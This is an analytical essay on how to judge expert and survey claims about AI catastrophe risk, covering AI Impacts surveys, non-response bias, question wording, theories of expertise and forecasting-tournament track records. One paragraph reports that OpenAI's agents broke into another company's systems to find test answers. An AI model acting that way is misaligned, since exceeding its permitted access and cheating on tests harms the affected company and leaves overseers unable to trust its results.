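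AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2024 figures below come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio.

| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 2,778 | 2,052, of which 1,580 counted |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median probability of extinction or similar | 5% | 10% |
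| Mean probability | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Share answering 10% or more, across three wordings | about 47% | 51% |
| Even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 2042 |
| Even chance that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 | 2098 |

Researchers had become only slightly more worried, even though the median answer doubled from 5% to 10%. The mean rose by about two percentage points, and the share answering 10% or more rose by only about four. That small shift was enough to double the median because people tend to answer in round numbers, and probably few choose anything between 5% and 10%.

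The 2024 results were also more than 18 months old when they came out, so they don't reflect the events of 2026. According to Portfolio, the people who ran the survey think it under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew its list from.

### What the people who didn't answer would have to think

Nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 didn't answer, so in principle the median of everyone invited could be almost anything. Commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the 2023 results, Paul Christiano asked how large the bias might be in practice. We can get some idea by working out what the non-respondents would have to think for that median to be below 1%.

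Let *r* be the response rate, *s* the share of respondents who put the risk below 1%, and *t* the share of non-respondents who do. The median for the whole group is below 1% only if

*rs* + (1 − *r*)*t* > 0.5

The response rate *r* was 0.10. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less, so *s* is at most 0.25. *t* must therefore be more than about 0.53, which means that more than half of the people who didn't answer would have to put the risk below 1%, compared with at most a quarter of those who did.

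This would require researchers who put the risk below 1% to be only a third as likely to answer as the rest. Of every 100 researchers invited, about 50 would be in that less worried group, and 2.5 of them would have replied, a response rate of 5%. The other 50 would have sent 7.5 replies, a rate of 15%.

That is possible, but it would be surprising because the invitation was so vague. In 2023, women answered at about two thirds of the average rate, one of the largest differences among the groups that AI Impacts compared. Some sceptics do avoid the survey on purpose. When AI Impacts asked non-respondents to the 2024 survey for their reasons, only 12 replied, but two said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down.

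The 10% median is much more fragile. Since 49% of respondents answered less than 10%, including the non-respondents would push the median below 10% if just over half of them would also have answered less than 10%.

A 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had about 4,250 respondents but a response rate of only 4%, according to AI Impacts. Grace, who runs a competing survey, adds that O'Donovan's team doesn't make clear how it chose whom to invite and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. A low response rate doesn't prove that a sample is biased. In the calculation above, the less worried half would have to be a third as likely to answer as the other half, whether the overall rate was 4% or 40%. But it is harder to be confident that no such difference exists when 96% of people don't answer.

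Paying respondents more could help measure non-response bias. A commenter on the 2023 results suggested inviting a random 4,000 researchers and offering them a higher fee, such as $100. Grace's similar idea is to pay some respondents much more than $50 and estimate the effect. If the answers stayed the same as more reluctant people joined, non-response would be a smaller worry.

### Hand-picked and self-selected samples

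Palisade Research's frominside.ai collects video testimonies in which AI company staff warn of extinction. Palisade admits the collection isn't meant to be representative, according to the Czech technology site SMARTmania. It approached people through its own contacts, those who agreed mostly had something to say, and members of safety teams are over-represented. Palisade had published 12 of its 22 interviews when SMARTmania wrote about the project.

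Jasmine Wang's guess about the July letter implies that the leading companies have about 15,000 staff. Even if only 1% of them shared the speakers' fears, that would be 150 people, more than enough to fill a website with videos. The videos are good evidence that some insiders are very worried, and viewers can judge the speakers' reasons, but they are almost no evidence of how common the worry is.

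Self-selection can also have a large effect when nobody picks the respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. The question was nearly the same as one in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers. Even before the event, the audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers. People who expect AI to go badly are presumably more likely to attend such an event. Some of the gap may have other causes, since the Harvard survey came more than two years later and its respondents chose from ranges.

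### What the question does to the answer

An unbiased sample can still give a misleading answer. Portfolio describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, apparently O'Donovan's, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about something more likely, so this result need not contradict the AI Impacts surveys. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 83% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI systems with badly set goals.

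Small changes in wording can also have large effects. The 2023 respondents expected machines to be able to do every job 69 years later than every task, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues also asked the question about tasks in two ways. Some respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines doing every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave the probability for certain fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years.

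In the 2023 survey, one group of researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similar, and their median answer was 5%. A different random group estimated the chance that this would happen because humans couldn't control AI, and their median was 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so no one could consistently consider it more likely. Perhaps naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine. Whatever the reason, a twofold difference between surveys may mean very little.

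Other question formats have changed answers far more. In an earlier study by Karger and colleagues, some college graduates were shown the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then gave their estimates as "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way.

AI Impacts replies that someone who means 0.0001% would write 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that researchers who have thought most about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers. This is a fair defence of the median, but Grace accepts that many answers of 0% or 1% may stand for something much smaller. If so, more than a quarter of respondents may believe the risk is below 1%, and less non-response bias would be needed to bring the true median down to that level.

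Definitions can matter even more. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The panel counted more than a million deaths as a catastrophe, but also losses of more than $100 billion or severe damage to democracy or privacy. The AI Impacts question is also ambiguous, because it combines extinction with permanent loss of power. Grace suspects that literal extinction is a small part of what respondents have in mind, although headlines often mention only extinction.

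Questions about policy are just as hard to compare. In 2024, AI Impacts asked what pace of AI progress would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future. Faster and slower progress each got 34%, and 29% chose the current pace. Two years later, more than half of the researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Opinion may well have shifted after the summer's incidents, but the two surveys don't show by how much, because the second asked specifically about the most advanced AI and included stopping it.

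Organisers can also misreport answers to a clear question. The Forecasting Research Institute reported a 23% chance of rapid AI progress, but the figure was a forecast of the share of its LEAP panel's votes that would go to the "rapid" scenario. A critic in the comments under *Introducing LEAP* found another mistake. Panel members would choose whichever of three scenarios was closest to reality, so they could vote for "rapid" even if AI had not done everything in its description, such as writing Pulitzer-worthy novels.

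## What each group knows, and what the public can judge

Surveys of AI researchers are useful only if the researchers know something about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. They know how AI systems work, but the outcome isn't known yet, so nobody has shown that they can predict it.

### What makes someone an expert

Goldman defines an expert as someone who has far more true beliefs about a subject than most people and can use them to answer new questions. By that definition, we can't yet tell who the experts on AI catastrophe are, because we don't know which beliefs about it are true. He also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the evidence and arguments well but may have reached the wrong conclusion. Both sides of the AI debate have many experts in this sense.

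Knowing the evidence helps only if that evidence bears on the question. Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, counts Isaac Newton as an expert on physics despite his mistakes, because he had enough of the evidence of his day and the skill to weigh it. Thomas Grundmann argues in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* that Franz Gall, who judged people's personalities from the shape of their skulls, was never an expert, because skull shape isn't evidence of personality. Someone who predicts extinction from the behaviour of today's AI models could be in Newton's position or Gall's, depending on how much we can learn from those models about far more capable ones, which the two sides also dispute.

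### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman's *novice/two-experts problem* is how a person with no reliable opinion of their own should choose between two apparent experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence that might help: the arguments each expert presents, agreement from other experts, appraisals of each expert by people who can judge expertise, the two experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

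Novices can rarely check an expert's premises, but Goldman thinks they can learn something by watching experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more. Debate performance is a poor guide to AI risk, because the worried side has usually spent longer on the arguments and would have more answers ready even if it were wrong. The journalist Jon Kåre Time cites a philosopher who points out that flat-earthers are also good at rebuttals (*How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, 2025).

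Agreement among experts counts for much more when they have judged the evidence separately, and Grundmann thinks a consensus of scientists is the best guide a layperson has. But there is no consensus on AI catastrophe, since prominent figures' estimates of its probability range from zero to near certainty.

Degrees and prizes are appraisals by other experts, and they can help people spot some impostors. But they can't help anyone choose between Hinton and LeCun, who shared a Turing Award. A prize for work on deep learning also doesn't show that either man can predict what society will do with the technology.

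Evidence about experts' interests is most useful when only one of the two has something to gain, but in the AI debate both sides usually do. Goldman worries more about biases that a whole field shares, because a novice can't detect them by comparing its members. For example, AI researchers of every opinion benefit if people think AI matters enormously.

Goldman thinks a track record may be the novice's best evidence. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and check. Someone who keeps getting such things right must know something that other people don't. A forecast of human extinction can't add to a track record in this way, because nobody would be left to check it if it came true. Forecasters can build up a record on nearer questions, such as when AI will pass a certain test, but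 being good at those may not make them good at predicting disasters.

The effects of even past events can be hard to judge. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (Levy, 2024) cites research linking the 2008 recession to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths, and other research finding that overall death rates tend to fall in recessions. If experts can't agree on how many people a recession killed, they may also disagree about whether a future AI incident proved anyone right.

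### What a layperson can check

Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more optimistic. She argues that anyone with a high school education and access to the web can judge whom to trust on scientific questions, by asking about three things:

- **Expertise.** Scientists who publish research in the field deserve more weight than scientists from other fields, and leaders of the field deserve the most.
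- **Honesty.** Warning signs include conflicts of interest, cherry-picked data, and false accusations of dishonesty against opponents.
- **Responsibility.** Trustworthy experts submit their work to other experts and respond to criticism.

A layperson who doesn't understand a subject can sometimes still see that an expert is ignoring criticism. Anderson imagines someone who denies evolution and claims that no fossils show one species turning into another. If a palaeontologist lists a series of whale ancestors whose hind legs gradually disappear, and the denier just repeats the claim, even someone who knows nothing about whales can tell that the denier hasn't answered.

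Anderson applied her criteria to climate change. With a simple web search, she found a survey of scientific papers in which 75% endorsed or took for granted that humans are changing the climate, and none rejected it. The same search on AI extinction would turn up famous scientists on both sides. In such cases, she advises suspending judgement until a consensus forms. That may be reasonable for someone who only wants to know the truth, but governments have to decide whether to restrict AI before then, because doing nothing is also a decision.

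Her signs of dishonesty and irresponsibility are more useful for AI, because a reader can apply them to one speaker at a time. A critic who keeps saying that Dario Amodei invented his fears for investors, without addressing the evidence that he discussed them in 2013, shows one of these signs. So does anyone who says that LeCun became a sceptic to sell his company's products, since he dismissed fears of an AI takeover years before he founded the company.

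Levy thinks philosophers should stop trying to solve Goldman's problem. You need to know a field well to tell whether its experts agree because of the evidence or because they copy one another, or whether a research grant distorts someone's views as much as a company salary does. People who reject climate science also care about credentials and funding, but they trust different institutions to tell them whose credentials are good and whose money is corrupting. Levy concludes that the criteria only help people extend the trust they already have to new sources, and won't correct people who trusted the wrong sources to begin with.

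This helps explain why comparing credentials rarely settles an argument about AI. But Levy's objection mostly applies to readers who want to decide which side is right. Readers who only want to adjust how likely they think a claim is can use weak evidence, and some of it takes no expertise to collect. Anyone can look up whether a speaker runs an AI company, or whether a forecast for a specific date came true. Levy accepts that reminders to check such things sometimes help.

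### Experts outside their field

Ballantyne uses the term *epistemic trespassing* for passing judgement on a subject outside one's competence. The chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel prizes, claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Researchers tested the doses and found that they didn't have the effects he promised.

Trespassing is hard to avoid when a question draws on several fields. For example, explaining the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs takes palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers. An expert in one field might defend answering the whole question by saying that the other fields have nothing relevant to add, that evidence from the expert's own field settles the matter, or that the expert's skills carry over. Ballantyne thinks these defences rarely succeed.

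He cites experiments on when skills carry over to new tasks. In one, schoolboys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster than other boys when the experimenters moved an underwater target to a new depth. In another, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve the same puzzle when it was about warfare. Skills seem to carry over best when the new task closely resembles the old one, and running a government doesn't much resemble training an AI model.

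Ballantyne suggests that experts learn the other field, work with people who know it, or stick to a narrower question. They can also make their claims conditional. An AI researcher could say that companies will lose control of their systems if governments don't intervene, and let people who study governments judge how likely intervention is.

Noah Smith asks in Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. The answer matters for AI because the industry would be judging itself if only people who build AI counted as experts on its dangers, while most sceptics would be excluded if only safety researchers counted. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers, people who make judgments outside their own field, can defend themselves more often than most philosophers think, but only if they have a good sense of when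 to defer and to whom. Everyone who gives a probability of AI catastrophe is trespassing somewhere, so it makes more sense to ask which parts of their estimate come from their own field than to dismiss them for trespassing.

### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

In 2016, Hinton said there was no need to train new radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. According to The Decoder, he compared the profession to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff without noticing. A commenter in the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* recalls him adding that it might take ten years, a period ending in November 2026.

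Hinton made one claim about AI and another about the radiology profession. The first has held up fairly well. Some AI tools now interpret medical images as well as trained radiologists, and sometimes better, according to Knowable Magazine. By early 2026, US regulators had cleared 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them for radiology. But he was wrong about the profession, since the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% over ten years, an economist told Fortune (2026).

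Hinton has explained the mistake more than once. In 2025, he told the New York Times that he had been speaking only about image analysis and was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He is being a little generous to himself, since his advice to stop training radiologists was about the whole profession.

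Hinton was more candid in a June 2026 interview for Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*. He said he had expected faster and cheaper readings to reduce the need for radiologists, but hospitals did more scans instead. He also hadn't known enough about the job. He had based his idea of it on a former student, a radiologist who didn't much like people and only interpreted scans. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, and says he was "way early".

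Hinton's two reasons have little to do with AI itself. An economist might have warned him that cheaper scans would lead to more scans, and almost any radiologist could have told him what other work radiologists do.

He may also have underestimated how useful a less accurate reader can be. In an interview with Knowable Magazine, the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz imagined an AI tool that finds 95% of the nodules in lung scans while radiologists find 90%. If their mistakes were independent, the two together would miss only 0.5%. A hospital that replaced its radiologists with the AI tool would miss 5%, ten times as many.

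Hinton's mistake is mainly a reason to discount his forecasts of how hospitals, companies and governments will respond to AI, and a much weaker reason to doubt what he says about the technology. A column on the conservative site Townhall used the mistake to argue against regulating AI, reasoning that if even Hinton can be this wrong, politicians and activists must know still less. That doesn't favour leaving AI alone, because people who don't understand an industry can underestimate its dangers as easily as exaggerate them.

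### Five questions in one

The question "Will AI cause a catastrophe?" can be split up in the same way as Hinton's forecast. The table shows who is likely to know most about each part, based on their training and access to evidence, not on measured accuracy.

| Part of the question | Who probably knows most | What they may lack |
|---|---|---|
| How fast will AI's capabilities grow? | Company researchers, outside evaluators, forecasters with good records | Company researchers may be selected for optimism about the technology, and outsiders can't see most unreleased models |
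| Can developers make AI do what they intend? | Alignment researchers in companies, universities and non-profits | Experience with systems far more capable than today's |
| Could an attack or takeover physically succeed? | Biologists, cybersecurity specialists, engineers who run power grids and other infrastructure | Knowledge of what future AI will be able to do |
| How will institutions respond? | Political scientists, economists, historians, regulators | Technical knowledge, and knowledge of what companies do in private |
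| How much risk is acceptable? | No group of specialists | Reliable estimates of the risk they are being asked to accept |

The Hugging Face hack raises several of these questions at once. Alignment researchers are the people to ask why OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems to find test answers. Security specialists can judge how hard the break-in was. Someone who has studied industrial accidents might explain better than a computer scientist why OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards, since that question is about how companies behave.

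An expert's estimate of AI risk can depend heavily on questions outside the expert's field. Suppose an AI researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that someone builds AI capable enough to be dangerous, and a 30% chance that such an AI would pursue goals its developers didn't intend. The researcher also thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI like this could physically cause a catastrophe, and a 40% chance that institutions would then fail to stop it. Multiplying the four gives a risk of 4.8%.

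Now suppose the researcher is exactly right about the first two figures, which are about AI, but each of the other two could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. The risk could then be anywhere from 0.24% to 19%, about an 80-fold range, and knowing more about AI would not narrow it.

The calculation is simpler than reality. People have to estimate each figure as if the earlier steps had already happened, and if they forget this, their answer may be much too low. The parts also affect one another, because strict rules could slow the growth of capabilities. And the calculation leaves out disasters in which AI does exactly what a terrorist wants. But splitting up the question can show where two people disagree, and whether either has expertise on that point. An AI researcher, for example, has no special authority on whether smaller disasters would force governments to act, as some LEAP panel members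 expected.

### What the public can judge

The last row of the table is for the public to judge. Suppose everyone agreed that an AI project had a 1% chance of killing a billion people and a 50% chance of curing most cancers. An AI researcher would have no more authority than a nurse or a bus driver to decide whether to go ahead, because that is not a technical question. Anderson argues that scientists have no special expertise on value judgements. Time makes the same point about the Covid pandemic, when epidemiologists knew how to slow the virus but had no exclusive knowledge of how to weigh freedom against illness and death.

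This leaves open which public should decide. An AI catastrophe could kill people in every country, but most people can't vote in the countries where the leading companies work.

People also know things about their own lives and jobs that experts don't. Anderson calls this "situated knowledge" and says it is often relevant to scientific questions. Teachers can see how chatbots affect their pupils' homework, and patients know whether an AI system at their clinic responded to what they said. The radiologists whose work Hinton misjudged were experts in medicine, but many would have been laypeople about deep learning.

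Hinton may have repeated his mistake in the same interview. He predicted that AI would replace everyone who works in call centres, whom he described as poorly trained and badly paid. The interviewer replied that people who work on AI for customer service say human agents now have longer conversations because AI handles the simple requests. Those people have an interest in saying that their product doesn't destroy jobs. Call-centre workers would be worth asking too, though they are better able to describe how their work has changed than to predict whether it will exist in ten years.

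Public opinion adds little on the technical parts of the question. Most people have never tested an AI model for dangerous behaviour, and their views on extinction probably come largely from the same few speakers in the news. A poll finding that half the public fears extinction is therefore only weak evidence that extinction is likely. It is better evidence of how institutions will respond, because politicians who want votes pay attention to voters' fears.

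### Can facts and values be separated?

Leaving facts to experts and values to the public may sound too neat. In *Science, Values, and Citizens*, Heather Douglas describes science as a continuing process of gathering and criticising evidence rather than a store of facts. Deciding what to study and when there is enough evidence involves values. Anderson agrees that values can have a legitimate role in building and assessing scientific theories.

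Calling something a "catastrophe" involves a value judgement, because someone has to decide whether the word covers only deaths or also severe damage to democracy. Calling a model "safe" involves one too. Suppose two evaluators both think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. One believes that missing a real danger would be nine times as bad as raising a false alarm, and so warns whenever the chance is above 10%. The other thinks the two mistakes are equally bad and warns only above 50%. The first calls the model dangerous and the second calls it safe, even though they agree about the evidence.

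Better questions can undo some of this mixing. If both evaluators gave a probability for a defined event, readers could see that they agreed about the facts and choose their own threshold for acting. Choosing which event to define and which tests to run would still involve value judgements. People's values may also affect their probability estimates, as the growing gap between American liberals and conservatives on extinction from AI suggests. The public therefore has good reason to want a say in which dangers researchers study and in what governments do about the results.

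## Whose forecasts about AI have come true

Nobody has a track record on AI catastrophe, but people have been forecasting AI's progress for years, and some of the dates they gave have passed. A group that predicted the recent advances may seem more trustworthy about the dangers too than one that didn't.

### How to score a forecast

You can score a forecast only if it gives a probability for a definite event by a definite date. The most common measure is the *Brier score*, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance that an AI model will pass a test this year, and another gives 60%:

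- If the model passes, they score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16.
- If it fails, they score (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36.

Under this rule, exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect an average score of 0.21 by saying 70% and 0.25 by saying 90%. A person who knows nothing can get 0.25 every time by saying 50%.

Nobody can score a prediction that AI "could soon change everything", because nothing that happens would contradict it. Murphy and colleagues complain that public debates about AI rarely produce forecasts precise enough to be proved wrong. Amodei put a 25% chance on things going "really, really badly" but gave no date. Even precise questions can have awkward answers. One LEAP panel question concerned government orders restricting the release of an AI system. On 12 June 2026, the US government cut off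 foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but the Forecasting Research Institute didn't count this because Anthropic had already released them.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock did the most to establish the practice of scoring experts. In the 1980s he began collecting forecasts from people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported that the 284 experts he studied did no better on average than simple rules such as assuming that current trends would continue, and that the famous ones tended to do worse than the lesser-known ones. Tetlock and others later ran tournaments to find better forecasters, whom they called superforecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably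 as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. But 300 days is short compared with the decades that many forecasts of AI risk cover.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In March 2022, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such risks because forecasters wait so long to learn whether they were right. Karger and Tetlock still helped run one that summer, with rules meant to reduce the problem.

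The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters and 89 were experts, mostly on particular risks such as AI, nuclear war and disease. They first made forecasts in private and then debated them online in teams. Because nobody could be paid for correctly forecasting human extinction, the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments, accuracy on shorter-term questions, and correct guesses about what other participants would say.

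Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains the two main definitions. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. The median forecasts for 2100 were:

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2% | 12% |
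| Extinction from AI, before the debate | 0.5% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI, after the debate | 0.38% | 3% |

During months of argument, the gap between experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' final figure was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, doubts that the debate caused even this much narrowing. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he says that news at the time may have reassured the experts.

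Some of the debate was poor. Karger describes an expert who based a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster who replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, found that many others suspected recent progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look at it closely enough to see why he disagreed. He also didn't notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise, though he met only a fraction of the participants.

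Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest a less flattering explanation, that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they won't soon be proved wrong. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. People who sincerely expect the danger to come late would also make such forecasts, so the overestimate is better evidence of bias.

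The choice of participants may also have widened the gap between experts and superforecasters. According to commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 42% of the experts had attended an Effective Altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. But selection could also have narrowed the gap. Karger says three superforecasters refused to join because they thought the risks weren't real, and he suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy trying to prevent disasters to take part.

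The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a longer discussion with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. It reports that the concerned group put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Lohn cites figures of 25% and 0.1% from the same project. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject, and Karger thinks that by the end they largely understood one another's arguments.

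They also looked for *cruxes* (questions whose answers would change one side's mind) that would be settled by 2030. They expected the best one they found to close only about one percentage point of the gap. If they have correctly predicted how they would change their minds, most of this disagreement will remain whatever happens in the next few years.

### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published that September, reports that both groups had underestimated AI, superforecasters more than experts did. The first three rows below are AI benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. The percentages are the probabilities each group gave to what happened.

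| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The experts did better than the superforecasters in this comparison, but neither group forecast well. If the Olympiad result is treated as a yes-or-no question, the experts' Brier score is 0.84 and the superforecasters' is 0.95, where lower is better. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

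Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

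The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. The two sets of forecasts probably came from different experts, so this doesn't show that any one person always expects too much. But it suggests that people may be optimistic about how fast their own field will move, and that this optimism looks like insight when the field speeds up.

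Both groups easily beat educated members of the public. Individual forecasters didn't beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, partly because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving numbers. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, roughly the difference between an average forecaster and one in the top sixth. But it still did not clearly beat the formula that extended the current trend.

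The Institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose views on long-term risk deserved more trust, but the correlations between accuracy and those views were all close to zero. Karger had expected "a muddy picture" a year earlier. The result is easier to believe because an organisation that promotes forecasting would presumably have preferred a clearer one.

### Benjamin Todd's comparison

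Most of those questions closed before the fastest progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened in the 18 months up to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, whatever the leaders said would happen in six months usually happened in six to 18. The leaders were therefore better guides than their critics allowed, but their timelines could be off by a factor of three.

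| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic earning $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| The largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026 | *AI 2027* | About $65 billion |
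| AI solving a mathematics problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054 | AI researchers | Apparently September 2026, awaiting formal validation |

*AI 2027* is among the most accurate forecasts in Todd's comparison, though many readers thought its timeline wildly aggressive when it came out. Todd says events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario, but that estimate comes from the team that wrote the scenario.

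The most striking row is the last, on the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics that each carry a $1 million reward. The median date in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 was about 2054. Less than two years later, AI seems to have solved one of the seven, on the equations that describe flowing fluids, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. A median date leaves half of the probability for earlier years, so one early result doesn't by itself prove the researchers badly wrong. Other groups were surprised too. The median LEAP expert gave AI only a 10% chance of solving such a problem, or substantially helping to, by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. Todd, who had given 7% by December 2027, calls his estimate "woefully off". He names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few who saw the progress in mathematics coming,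 though Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd has an angle because he co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that encourages people to work on AI risk and also published the interview with Karger. In March 2025, he argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. A finding that the hype was roughly right suits him. He also chose which forecasts to compare and didn't calculate scores for the groups. But he publishes his own misses with the figures, so readers can check them.

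The timing of his comparison may also favour his conclusion. In October, a forecast for the end of 2026 that was too slow may already have been proved wrong, but one that was too fast can't be until 31 December. For example, Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue this year may turn out to be too high.

Some groups did better than his title suggests. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median survey forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was 20 percentage points, on a cybersecurity test. These forecasters also tended to underestimate progress, but only slightly.

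### Does being right about progress make someone right about danger?

Hanania separates two predictions: that AI will get much better very fast, and that it will transform the world. People who worry about AI catastrophe can now say that others should believe them about where AI leads because they were right about how fast it would improve, but this argument treats the two predictions as one. Hanania thinks the people who made the first were clearly correct, which makes it more puzzling that growth and employment have changed so little. Todd agrees that AI has had no large effect on either so far, and notes that most forecasters, himself included, expected none by now. So the same people could greatly underestimate how fast AI would improve and still be roughly right about its effect on the economy. Hinton's forecast about radiologists was the reverse, more accurate about what AI would be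 able to do than about its effect on their jobs.

Forecasting an AI catastrophe also requires judging whether AI systems will pursue dangerous goals and whether anyone will stop them. Predicting benchmark results, even accurately, doesn't test either skill.

The tournament suggests that the speed of progress explains only part of the disagreement. Astral Codex Ten quotes its report as saying that the median superforecaster's estimate of AI extinction by 2100 rose from 0.38% to 1% when human-level AI was assumed to arrive by 2070, which was still a third of the experts' 3%. In the follow-up project, the sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outdo humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 and the concerned group gave 88%, so they disagreed mainly about what would happen after that.

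Speed may matter more than this, because many of the sceptics apparently thought AI was dangerous but that the danger was far off. When Karger's team asked about the next 1,000 years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, which could be extinction or another disaster, and the concerned group gave 40%. Someone who thought the danger was far off because they expected slow progress should now expect it sooner.

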